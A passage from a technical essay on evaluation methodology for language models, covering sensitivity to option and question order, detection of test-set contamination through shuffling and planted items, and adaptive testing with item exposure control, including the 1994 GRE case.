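| All three | 26 | 0.11 |

More variants give a model more chances to make a mistake. Option order had the most variants but the smallest effect, so the comparison, if anything, understates the effect of the scoring method. Shuffling the options without changing the rest of the harness does not address the largest source of variation.

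With plain lettered options, the leading model, gemma4-31b, scored between 87.3% and 88.6% in all six orders. It answered 80.3% of the items correctly in all six, so some individual answers did change, but the changes nearly cancelled out. Across all 26 configurations, though, its score ranged from 31% to 89%. With digits as labels, no model scored above 63% in any order. Changing the format shifts many items in the same direction, so its effect is part of the offset, and averaging over any number of shuffles in a single format doesn't remove it.

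The same holds for first place. gemma4-31b came first under all six orders in two of the lettered formats, and qwen3-14b did so with digit labels. Shuffling changed the winner only in the fourth format, where the two models were never more than 27 items apart. Two other models each came first in one of the configurations without a list of options, one by a single item and the other by three.

Parupudi goes further and argues that the order of neighbouring models in the ranking depends on unstable items. For each pair of neighbours, Parupudi isolated the items on which neither model's result changed across the 26 configurations. Five of the eleven pairs had identical results on all these items, and four more differed on only one. On average, 95.7% of the gap between neighbours came from the remaining items. But this filter keeps only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 items for each pair, so a small real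 difference could easily go undetected. The items that best separate strong models from weak ones were also somewhat less stable than average, which is a problem for anyone who shortens a benchmark by keeping only those items.

The figures for format and scoring may not reflect ability alone. The harness allowed only eight tokens for a written answer and counted unreadable answers as wrong, which may explain some of the loss. The two configurations without a list are also similar to each other, and a different version of the method might cause a smaller loss. The study included none of the leading proprietary models.

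Its TruthfulQA items show how an offset can go unnoticed in a test. TruthfulQA has no fixed number of options, so the study built each item from the right answer followed by three wrong ones. The right answer to all 679 items was therefore A in the original order. Parupudi writes that five of the six orders move it, but the published list of orders shows that only three do. The study drew its five shuffles at random once and applied each to every item, and two of them happened to leave the first option in place. The right answer is at A in three orders, at D in two, at B in one and never at C. A model that always answers A would score 100% on these items in the original order and 50% on average over all six. Rotation would have reduced that average to 25%.

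Ten of the twelve models did worse on TruthfulQA with the correct answer first than in the first shuffled order, which puts it last. Only llama3.2-3b gained much, by 19 points, and it still ranked last overall. Without TruthfulQA, the shares for option order, prompt format and scoring method are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.33, almost the same as before.

Clues in the text of the options, such as their length, also remain after shuffling. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports tests in which models were given the options of legal questions without the questions, and still beat chance. To test whether position bias explained this, the researchers put the right answer in each of the four positions for 400 items and three models. The averages stayed within 2.2 points of the scores in the original order, so the above-chance scores came from something in the wording.

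### How current models respond to order

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models the American law school admission test, which has five options per question. Shuffling the options changed 0.5–6.2% of answers from the larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 25–30% of answers from two small ones. Ku found no systematic preference for any position.

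This is only partial evidence that the problem is solved, because a nearly perfect score limits how much order can matter. If an answer differs between two orders, at least one of the two is wrong. A model that averages 98.8%, GPT-5's score on the larger set of 1,037 questions, can therefore change at most 2.4% of its answers between two orders.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) tested six current language models on 1,700 questions at the level of graduate study and law exams, where accuracy has more room to change than on easier questions. Each model answered every question eight times, with the answer options in their original order, in reverse, and in six random orders. Accuracy ranged from about 56% to 72% depending on the model, but no model's accuracy varied by more than 2.6 points between orders.

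Many individual answers changed despite that stability. When the researchers reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 right answers, gained 62 and switched from one wrong answer to another on 52 questions. The net gain was six right answers out of 1,700 questions. Of the questions it initially answered correctly, it got 11% wrong at least once across all eight presentations, and it was the steadiest of the six models. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the figure was 48%.

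The study had a control that most work on option order lacks. Song and colleagues also asked each question eight times in the same order. They did this for the language models and for Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer, together with twelve open imitations of it. The table gives the share of initially right answers that went wrong at least once:

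| Model | Same order, eight times | Eight presentations, reordered |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Jev (two versions) | 8.8–9.2% | 27.0–27.8% |
| Imitations of Jev | 0–1.3% | 23.2–64.2% |

Most of what looks like sensitivity to order in GLM-5.3-Flash is ordinary variation between runs. The imitations of Jev, by contrast, rarely change their answers when the order is fixed, so rerunning the test would make them look almost perfectly reliable. Yet a new order turns between a quarter and two thirds of their right answers into wrong ones. They behave like the constant input of 0.3Δ, whose error stays the same until dither changes it.

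Taking the most common answer across the eight orders added only 0.5 points for GPT-6.1-sol, about one point for Jev and 5.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, which had the most random variation to average out. Even when a language model gave the same answer in all eight orders, it was wrong about one time in five.

The experiment measures the effect of an option's position but not the effect of its letter, because each option kept its label when it moved. The option labelled A was still labelled A at the bottom of the list, so a model that always answered A would have chosen the same option all eight times and looked perfectly stable. A tester who shuffled options this way would leave letter preferences in the offset.

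### An error to remove or a weakness to report

A preference for the letter A comes from the model being tested, unlike rounding errors, which come from the quantizer and which everyone agrees should be removed. Dither theory therefore can't be used to decide whether the preference belongs in the score.

If a test is meant to measure knowledge of chemistry, there is a good case for averaging out the effect of option order. People who ask a chatbot about chemistry rarely supply four lettered answers, so a weakness that appears only with lettered answers is a poor guide to how well the chatbot will do. Gupta and colleagues disagree. They argue that someone who really knows an answer will choose it wherever it appears, so a model that changes its answer when the options are shuffled did not quite know it.

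Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks under full rotation and measured the flip rate, which is the share of items whose chosen option changes. Flips were concentrated on items where the model's two leading options had nearly the same probability. Across models and benchmarks, the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). A flip therefore often reflects partial knowledge of the item and contains information about the model.

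They also prove that a common measure of letter bias, the standard deviation of the shares of answers that go to each letter, mixes two things:

letter bias = flip rate × positional skew

The positional skew is the same standard deviation, calculated only from the items that flip. The always-A model chooses a new option under every rotation on the 500 items it does not know, so its flip rate is 0.5. All its answers on those items go to A, so its skew is 0.433. Multiplying the flip rate by the skew gives 0.217. A model that flips more often but has a milder skew could have the same letter bias.

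Remedies that look equally good can change different factors. Ok and colleagues compared one that estimates the model's general preference for each letter and scales the probabilities to compensate with another that combines the probabilities from each order with those from its reverse. Both roughly halve the dependence of accuracy on the letter of the right answer. But the first leaves almost as many flips as before, while the second removes about a third of them, partly because the model settles on the same wrong option every time. A tester who saw only the lower flip rate might wrongly conclude that the model knew more.

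Developers often ask a model which of two answers is better, and for this use sensitivity to order is a fault. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini predict which of two answers people would prefer. Swapping the answers lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.56 to 0.51. A model used this way usually sees each pair in only one order, so a benchmark that averages both orders would overstate its reliability, unless its users also ask in both orders.

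Mean accuracy over a rotation and the flip rate measure different things, and Ok and colleagues and *Maya a1* report both. That seems better than combining them into one strict score, such as the share of items answered correctly in every order. That share drops as the tester adds orders, so it cannot be compared between studies that used different numbers of them. The flip rate also needs a baseline from repeated runs in the same order. Without one, GLM-5.3-Flash would seem to lose 48% of its right answers because of reordering, but it loses 42% even when the order is unchanged.

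## Shuffling the order of questions, and using shuffles to detect memorised tests

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard benchmarks reset a model's state before each item and test the items independently. Each question is a separate request and the model's parameters stay fixed, so the answer to question 17 cannot depend on whether question 16 was about algebra or law, and the score is the same in any order. Shuffling the questions therefore cannot turn any part of the offset into noise. The quantizer in dither theory has no memory either, so rounding the same thousand readings in a different order gives the same thousand errors, with the same average.

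A few answers may still change between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models can respond differently to the same prompt even with random sampling turned off. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes this mainly to batching. Servers process several users' requests together, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how it rounds the sums. Reordering the questions can change the batches, but so can rerunning the test in the same order.

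Some harnesses let testers shuffle items anyway. Inspect, the harness of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has one option for shuffling items and another for limiting their number. If a tester shuffles a benchmark and then runs only the first 100 items, the shuffle matters, but only because it determines which items the model sees.

### Worked examples and shared prompts

Order can matter when items share a context. Testers often put a few solved examples before a question to show the model what to do. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of reordering these examples and replacing them. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 questions. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 points across sets. Part of this may be ordinary variation between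 runs, which the design does not separate out. The models were small or medium-sized open ones plus GPT-5-nano, which had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across orders. Early work on GPT-3 had found accuracy swings of tens of points.

A harness that uses one order of examples throughout samples only one order, however many questions it asks. The same kind of error occurs when a tester moves the options of every item by the same number of places. In both cases, the tester can fix it by using a new order for each question or by doing several runs with different orders. A tester can also exploit a fixed order by searching for one that raises the score. Li and colleagues tried different orders on a separate set of questions and kept the best. In classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to get over 98% of the accuracy of the best order they knew of. However, an order that suited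 one mathematics benchmark did no better than average on another.

Questions can interfere with each other more strongly when they share a prompt. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models by putting several questions in each prompt. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.2% on easy word problems whether they were given singly or in groups of up to twelve. On problems from AIME 2024, a demanding school mathematics competition, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 52.5% when each prompt held two to five problems. Models answered questions near the start of a prompt more accurately than later ones. DeepSeek-R1 often skipped later questions altogether, while some weaker models used up much of their output on the first question. Scores were higher when easy questions came before hard ones than when the order was reversed.

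Pan and colleagues rotated the questions so that each appeared once in every position. This treats all questions alike, but it doesn't cancel the effect of position. Accuracy is lower in later positions, so the rotated score stays below the score for single questions. Whether that loss is an error depends on whether the test should measure work on one problem or on several at once. Rotating questions, like rotating answer options, also keeps the same items next to each other, so averaging out the effect of a hard preceding question would require shuffling the list before dividing it into prompts.

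Not every study finds a loss. In *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025), two models answered 1,300 questions from 13 datasets in batches, in random order within each batch. Their accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and their reasoning was shorter. Differences in question difficulty may explain part of the disagreement, since Pan and colleagues also found almost no loss for strong models on easy questions. However, *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) treats the loss as a problem that still affects frontier models, and cites evidence that models often spend more reasoning on earlier questions than on those worth more points.

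### Agents that remember earlier tasks

An agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, for example by operating a web browser. Some agents write notes after each task and consult them later, so the order of the tasks determines which notes the agent has when it starts each one. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two such memory systems with GPT-5-mini. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web-browsing tasks, an agent without memory completed 54.8%. One of the memory systems, ReasoningBank, raised that score by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, a gain small enough to be chance, but lowered it by 4.5 points in shuffled orders.

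The usual order runs roughly from easy to hard. In parts of the benchmark, the agent without memory succeeded on about 75% of the early tasks and on fewer than 40% of those after the 150th. Ye and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote the tasks began with the simpler ones. Real users do not send their requests in order of difficulty, so for most purposes the advantage of the usual order counts as part of the offset, and shuffling removes it.

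But shuffling requires more runs than the number of tasks suggests. If the agent draws a wrong lesson from an early task, it may apply that lesson to hundreds of later ones, so errors on different tasks are not independent. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times in the same order and found that memory increased the spread between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of 48 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 10 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but they show that a single run is not enough.

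Some evaluations study the effect of order instead of averaging over random orders. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, treats the sequence as part of the problem the agent must solve. *AgentStream* (2026) accordingly tests agents on one kind of task at a time, on several kinds in a fixed sequence, and on a random mixture. The mix of tasks can matter as much as their order. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), which used GPT-6.1 Terra, an agent gained an average of 3.5 points from experience, but lost an average of 1.7 points when one kind of task was left out.

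To separate learning from testing, Lin and colleagues let an agent learn from five tasks in a set order, save its notes after each one, and test a read-only copy on other tasks. So the order of the test tasks no longer matters, although the order of the learning tasks still does.

### The order of a file as evidence

Shuffling the questions can reveal whether a model saw the test during training, even when the shuffle is useless for scoring. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) builds a test on this idea. It assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the benchmark's makers published the file. A model that never saw the file would then assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one only by chance, whereas a model trained on several copies may have learned which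 question comes next.

The test puts the questions in one context on purpose. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and its logarithm for a file of n items is

log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each term after the first is the log probability of an item given all the items before it. If the model has memorised the file, these terms are higher in the published order. The procedure is as follows:

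1. Join the items in their published order and compute the log probability of the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items m times and compute the log probability of each shuffled text.
3. Count the shuffles that are more probable than the published order, and calculate p = (1 + count)/(m + 1).

A test with 99 shuffles compares 100 orders, including the published one. If the model never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to take any rank, so it has a 1/100 chance of coming first. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.01, however thoroughly the model memorised the file.

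The model may assign a higher probability to some orders than to others, for instance to those that put similar questions together. This doesn't bias the check for memorisation if the published order is random, because that order is no more likely than any other shuffle to put similar questions together. Dither's guarantee likewise holds for every input because of how the engineer draws the noise, and doesn't depend on any property of the signal.

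Very small p-values would need an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also divided each file into 50 consecutive shards and shuffled the items within each. For each shard, they subtracted the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version. They then used a t-test to check whether the average difference across shards was above zero. This test can produce very small p-values from about 50 shuffles per shard, but those p-values are only approximate.

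To see what the test could detect, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on Wikipedia text and planted ten test sets in the training data. The shard test gave these results:

| Copies planted | Test sets | Items in each | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 500–1,000 | 0.16–0.48 |
| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less |
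| 50 | PIQA, two parts of MMLU | 611–1,533 | 10⁻³⁸ or less |
| 100 | One part of MMLU | 544 | 10⁻³⁸ or less |

In a second experiment, with one to seven copies of each set, the limit of detection was around four copies. The test missed sets with one copy but detected some with two. Larger models memorise more, so the limit may be lower for them.

Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, on eight benchmarks. Apart from signs of mild contamination with MMLU, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. They regard that result as borderline, because one such value is not very surprising in about thirty tests.

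A model trained on the benchmark can still get a high p-value, because the test detects only verbatim copies in the published order. It misses paraphrases and files that a developer shuffled before training. The test also requires the model's probabilities for a given text, which a company may not disclose.

### False alarms from files that were never shuffled

The guarantee against false accusations fails if the published order was not random. *Excess Separability* (2026), which covers a related way of detecting contamination, argues that exchangeability is exact only when randomisation creates it. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files were not exchangeable, and urged benchmark makers to shuffle their files before publication and to say so.

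Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, ran into this problem with PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. With 10,000 shuffles, LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.002, but BLIP-2, an older model with no known training on medical questions, had a p-value of 0.0016. PathVQA groups its questions by source slide, and Xu and colleagues concluded that this grouping had caused the low p-values. When they sorted the questions by a scrambled version of their identifiers, the signal disappeared for both models.

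On another set, OmniMedVQA, five models had p-values below 0.003 and BLIP-2 had 1.000. BLIP-2's value is weaker support for the five detections than Xu and colleagues take it to be. On an exchangeable file, the p-values of clean models spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a value this close to 1 is as surprising as one close to 0. Either the order of this file is not random, or the scoring produced many ties.

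### Shuffling the options to find memorised items

Shuffling the answer options can serve the same purpose for a single question. In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) compute the probability a model assigns to a four-option question in each of the 24 possible orders of its options. They flag the question if the published order is the most probable. A model with no preference among the orders would trigger the flag on one question in 24, or 4.2%.

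They trained LLaMA2-7B on 500 MMLU questions and tested the method on these and 500 others. After one pass over the training questions, the method correctly sorted 71% of the 1,000 into training and other questions, and after ten passes 91%. The published figures imply that after ten passes it flagged 486 of the 500 training questions, but also 77 of the other 500, compared with about 21 expected by chance. The excess may arise partly because some MMLU questions list their options in a natural order, such as numbers by size, which any model may find more probable. LLaMA2 may also have seen some of the questions before. In a parallel experiment with Qwen2-7B and the Chinese benchmark CMMLU, the method flagged only 23 of the 500 other questions after five passes, close to the chance rate.

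A developer can weaken the method by shuffling the options before training. Ni and colleagues tried to counter this by looking for any one order whose probability stood out from the rest. This was no better than chance after one training pass, and after ten it was right at most 80% of the time on MMLU and 85% on CMMLU. In a survey of 35 open models, the original method flagged 42% of the questions in CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark, for Qwen2-72B. Models outside the Qwen family had rates roughly a tenth as high, so a natural-looking order of options is unlikely to fully explain Qwen2-72B's rate. *AnesSuite* (2025), which presents a benchmark on anaesthesiology, applied the same check to 500 of its own questions and found low rates for most models.

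### Planting items with random answers

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) marks a test before publication so that testers can later detect models trained on it. The name refers to the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money. The method adds phrases such as "Trust your intuition" to some of the questions. For each phrase, it picks one answer letter at random and marks that letter as correct on every question with the phrase. A model that trains on the file may learn to choose the letter whenever it sees the phrase. The tester then checks, for each phrase, whether the model's most frequent answer is the planted letter.

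Suppose there are B phrases and K options. A clean model's favourite answer to each phrase cannot depend on letters that the tester drew at random, so each match has a probability of 1/K, independently of the others. The number of matches follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least t matches is

P(matches ≥ t) = Σ (B choose i) · (1/K)ⁱ · (1 − 1/K)^(B−i), summed from i = t to B

With eight phrases and ten options, the chance that a model that has not seen the file matches seven or more is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or about 7 in ten million. The letters must be random because, if the tester had planted A for every phrase, a model that always answers A would match all eight without having seen the file. With random letters, that model has a one in ten chance of matching each phrase, like any other clean model.

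Cheng and colleagues replaced a tenth of the questions in two multiple-choice benchmarks with planted ones and trained five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the altered benchmarks. With eight phrases, every trained model matched the planted answer for at least seven, and no clean model matched it for more than one. The method also worked on Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, where the planted answer was a particular opening sentence. With six phrases, the lowest score for a trained model on Alpaca was four matches, which a clean model would have a 0.13% chance of reaching.

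DyePack needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models that do not reveal their probabilities. The calculation limits false accusations but does not guarantee detection, because a developer may find and remove the planted questions. It is also impossible to add such questions to a benchmark that is already public.

### Why the published version must stay fixed

Dither uses a new random draw at every reading to break up a regularity. The detection methods instead need a regularity that a model can learn, and they use randomness to show that it would be unlikely to arise by chance. DyePack makes its random draw once, before publication, and must then keep it unchanged.

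If a website reshuffled a benchmark file for every download, and ten copies ended up in a model's training data, the model would have seen ten different orders once each. The test by Oren and colleagues would probably miss the contamination. The model's score would still be too high, because every copy contained the same questions and answers.

In this respect the methods resemble subtractive dither, in which the receiver uses its copy of the noise to remove it from the signal. A tester instead uses knowledge of the published order or the planted letters to detect their influence on a model's behaviour. The tester can still shuffle the options during the evaluation, since that does not change the published file. But the tester cannot correct the score by subtraction, because a p-value measures the strength of the evidence for contamination, not how many points the model gained from it. A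 tester who finds contamination therefore needs questions that the model has not seen.

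## Drawing questions at random from a pool

A tester who needs unseen questions can keep a pool of thousands and draw a few hundred at random for each test. Selecting questions at random has a closer counterpart in dither theory than shuffling their order does, because a pass-or-fail question is a coarse quantizer.

### A question as a one-bit quantizer

Suppose a model's ability is a number θ between 0 and 1, and each item has a difficulty b on the same scale. The model passes an item if θ is at least b and fails otherwise. Each item therefore rounds θ to 1 or 0, which makes it a one-bit measurement of ability.

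If every item has a difficulty of 0.5, models with abilities of 0.3 and 0.49 both fail them all, while a model with an ability of 0.5 passes every one. A thousand such items therefore provide no more information than one. Similarly, a constant input of 0.3Δ rounds to 0 however often the engineer reads it.

If the difficulties are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model of ability θ passes a share θ of the items, so a model at 0.3 scores 30%. A model passes an item of difficulty b when θ − b is at least 0, so varying the difficulty has the same effect as adding noise to the ability. Evenly spread difficulties therefore correspond to uniform dither one step wide, which made an input of 0.3Δ round up 30% of the time.

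The difficulties can be spread evenly instead of randomly. With 1,000 items at evenly spaced difficulties, the score is never more than 0.05 percentage points from θ. With 1,000 difficulties drawn at random, a model with θ = 0.3 still scores 30% on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Random selection is useful mainly when nobody has measured the difficulties, because it reproduces the pool's mix of easy and hard items on average.

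Random drawing also reproduces a bad mix of difficulties in the pool. If the difficulties are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a model with an ability of 0.3 scores 60%, and every model above 0.5 scores 100%. The test can't distinguish between those top models, whichever questions the tester draws, just as a quantizer that clips gives the same output for every input above its range.

### Item response theory

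Real models fail some easy items and pass some hard ones. Item response theory, which comes from the testing of people, therefore replaces the sharp threshold with a probability. In its two-parameter version, a model of ability θ passes an item with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Ability and difficulty can now take any value, though most lie between about −3 and 3. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. The other parameter, the item's discrimination a, sets how steeply the probability of passing rises with ability. A model one unit above the difficulty passes with a probability of 73% if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3. A three-parameter version adds a minimum probability, for example to allow for lucky guesses.

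The formula is equivalent to a sharp threshold with random noise added to θ. The noise represents factors specific to one model and one item, such as whether the training data happened to cover the topic. Because of this noise, scores rise smoothly with ability even when all the items have the same difficulty, as they would with added dither. But the noise is not uniformly distributed, so the average score is an S-shaped function of θ, and the tester has to convert it back to an ability.

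To estimate the parameters, testers need results from many models on the same items. Truong and Koyejo call the table of results the response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item. The matrix for SWE-bench, a test of software repair, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Each of its rows represents a model plus the software that lets it work as an agent, so the estimated ability is that of the two combined.

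The estimates give more weight to items with high discrimination, so two models with the same score can have different estimated abilities. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Two models scored 83.3%, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate had done better on the hard items, which discriminated more.

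### What a random draw leaves in the score

Suppose that a model can work out the answers to half the items in a pool of 10,000. It has also memorised the answers to 20% of the pool, a mixture of easy and hard items. It passes all the memorised items and half of the others, so its expected score is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

Every random draw from the pool has an expected score of 60%. Scores vary between draws, but averaging over many draws does not bring the result down to 50%. The contamination adds 10 points to the offset, because the draw changes which memorised items appear in the test but not how many appear on average.

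If T is the score without contamination and m is the memorised share of the pool, the expected score is

S = T + m(1 − T)

The gain is 10 points for a model that would otherwise score 50% but only 2 points for one that would otherwise score 90%, so weaker models gain more, as they do from lucky guesses. A tester could solve for T, as in the correction for guessing, but would first need to know m, the share of items that the model has memorised. Testers can't work out m from the test itself, as they can work out the probability of a lucky guess from the number of options.

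Random selection does help when the contamination is confined to a small part of the pool. If testers had published one fixed set of 500 items and the model had memorised only those, it would score 100% on that set. A fresh draw of 500 from the whole pool would contain about 25 of those items, and its expected score would be 52.5%.

A model that has memorised answers gets a higher estimated ability under item response theory, so the theory does not remove the offset. Contamination also breaks the theory's assumption that results on different items are independent once ability is fixed. A model trained on a leaked file may know hundreds of the file's answers at once, so its estimated ability can be wrong by far more than the calculated margin of error.

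### How a pool wears out

Every test also exposes some of the pool. When a tester runs a commercial model, the company's servers receive the questions, even if the company never sees the official answers. If each test draws 500 items at random from 10,000, a given item stays out of one test with probability 0.95 and out of 20 tests with probability 0.95²⁰, about 0.36. After 20 tests, about 64% of the pool will have appeared at least once.

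The last column of this table gives the expected score on the next test in the worst case, where the model has memorised the answer to every item that has appeared and would otherwise score 50%:

| Tests so far | Share of pool seen | Expected score on the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 70.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 92% | 96.2% |

A fixed plan would avoid repeated questions for the first 20 tests. The tester could divide the pool into 20 blocks of 500 and use each block once. With independent draws, about 62% of the items in the twentieth test have appeared in earlier tests. Once the blocks run out, the tester needs new items.

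### Adaptive tests and the GRE

Exam boards dealt with overused question pools long before AI developers did, mainly in computerised adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. If candidates passed every question below their ability and failed every question above it, such a test could start at a difficulty of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, continue at 0.25 after a fail or 0.75 after a pass, and keep halving the interval. Ten questions would narrow the candidate's ability to an interval of about a thousandth of the scale. A test with evenly spread difficulties would need about a thousand questions for the same precision.

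The gain is smaller with real items. Eggen (2001), in *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated a mathematics placement test with three methods of choosing items:

| Method | Average number of items | Correct placements |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed paper test | 25 | 87.0% |
| Computer test, random items | 20.2 | 85.2% |
| Computer test, most informative items | 14.2 | 88.3% |

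Choosing the most informative items gave slightly better decisions with far fewer questions. But this method used only about 100 of the 250 items in the pool and put some of them in more than half of the tests. With random selection, each item appeared in 15–20% of the tests.

Using the same items heavily is a security risk. Candidates who know an item in advance find it easier than its recorded difficulty implies, so the test overestimates their ability (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007, *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*).

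The best-known failure involved the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools run by the Educational Testing Service (ETS). ETS introduced an adaptive computer version in November 1993 and offered it almost every day. In late 1994 the test preparation company Kaplan sent 20 employees to take it once each and remember what they could. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), together they collected 70–80% of the questions. ETS suspended the test until 3 January, although Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994) reported that ETS had no evidence that real candidates had used the method.

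ETS knew about the risk. The previous year, it had published *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993), a report on ways to limit how often each item appears. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, draws on court documents from ETS's later lawsuit against Kaplan. The documents show that ETS used a single pool until September 1994 and a second one for the next three months. One of ETS's test designers had warned that no amount of exposure control could stop an organised group from memorising and sharing items. ETS's president also acknowledged that the tests Kaplan's employees took overlapped heavily.

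ETS promised to show each question to a smaller share of candidates. It also planned more pools and hundreds of extra questions, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995). Kaplan needed 20 people because each could remember only part of a test, but a company whose model takes a test on its own servers can keep every question.

### Exposure control

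Georgiadou and colleagues describe several ways to keep an adaptive test from overusing its most informative questions. One is to choose each question at random from the few most informative, such as the top five. An older version randomises only the start of the test. It draws the first question from the top five, the second from the top four, and so on until it always takes the most informative one.

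A method by Sympson and Hetter (1985) sets an explicit limit on how often each item may appear, such as 20% of tests:

1. Simulate a large number of tests and record how often the program selects each item.
2. Give each item a probability k. If the program selects the item more often than the limit allows, k is the limit divided by the selection rate. Otherwise k is 1.
3. Simulate again with these probabilities and adjust them until no item appears much more often than the limit.
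4. In the real test, whenever the program selects an item, use it with probability k. If chance rules it out, move on to the next best item.

For example, an item that the program selects in 50% of tests gets a k of 0.4, so it appears in 20% of them. The simulation must be repeated because rejecting an item sends more candidates to other items.

Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, worked out how these rates determine the overlap between two tests, meaning the share of one test's items that also appear in the other. For tests of L items from a pool of n, the average overlap over many tests is

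overlap = L/n + (n/L) × V

where V is the variance of the exposure rates, or how unevenly the program uses the pool. Random selection makes V zero, which gives the lowest possible overlap. For a test of 20 items from a pool of 360, that minimum is 5.6%. In a simulation with those numbers, choosing the most informative items produced an overlap of about 30%, and the Sympson–Hetter method, together with a rule that balanced the topics, reduced it to under 10%.

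A bigger pool is not enough by itself to prevent overlap. Chen and colleagues cite another simulation, without exposure control, in which doubling the pool from 360 to 720 items lowered the overlap only from 37% to 34%. The program kept selecting the same few attractive items.

Exposure control also cannot reduce the total number of exposures. A 20-question test exposes 20 questions however they are chosen, so the average exposure rate in a pool of 360 is always 5.6%. Exposure control spreads these exposures over more questions, which makes a stolen list of questions less useful for each later test but also exposes more of the pool.

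Current methods treat the choice between precision and security as adjustable. Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, describe a system for the Duolingo English Test that selects item j with a probability proportional to

w_j × r_j^β

where r_j is the information that the item is expected to provide and w_j is a weight that limits its use. Leaving the weights aside, a β of 0 makes every item equally likely, and a very large β means that the program always takes the most informative one. In 100,000 simulated sessions with a target of 1% for the most-used item, its actual exposure was 1.1–1.2%. The program used a pool of 595 items about as evenly as if it had used 300 of them equally often.

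Drawing questions at random serves a different purpose from dither. An exam board does it so that candidates cannot prepare for the particular questions they will get. Random selection offers no protection once someone has memorised the whole pool.

### Adaptive selection in AI benchmarks

AI developers have adopted adaptive testing mainly to save computing time. Fluid Benchmarking, the method that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues present in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), starts from published results of 102 language models and estimates the difficulty and discrimination of every item in six benchmarks. When it tests a new model, it estimates the model's ability after each answer and then selects the unused item with the highest Fisher information,

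I = a² × P × (1 − P)

The information is highest when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability, so that P is 1/2 and I is a²/4. Doubling an item's discrimination therefore quadruples its maximum information. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. With 16 well-matched items, the standard error is about 0.5 if a is 1 and 0.25 if a is 2.

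Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on successive versions of six models during training. They compared it with drawing items at random, and used two ways of scoring the random items. These are the results for 100 items per benchmark, where lower figures are better:

| Method | Error in predicted rank | Fluctuation during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, share answered correctly | 16.9 | 19.8 |
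| Random items, estimated ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Most informative items, estimated ability | 8.7 | 6.1 |

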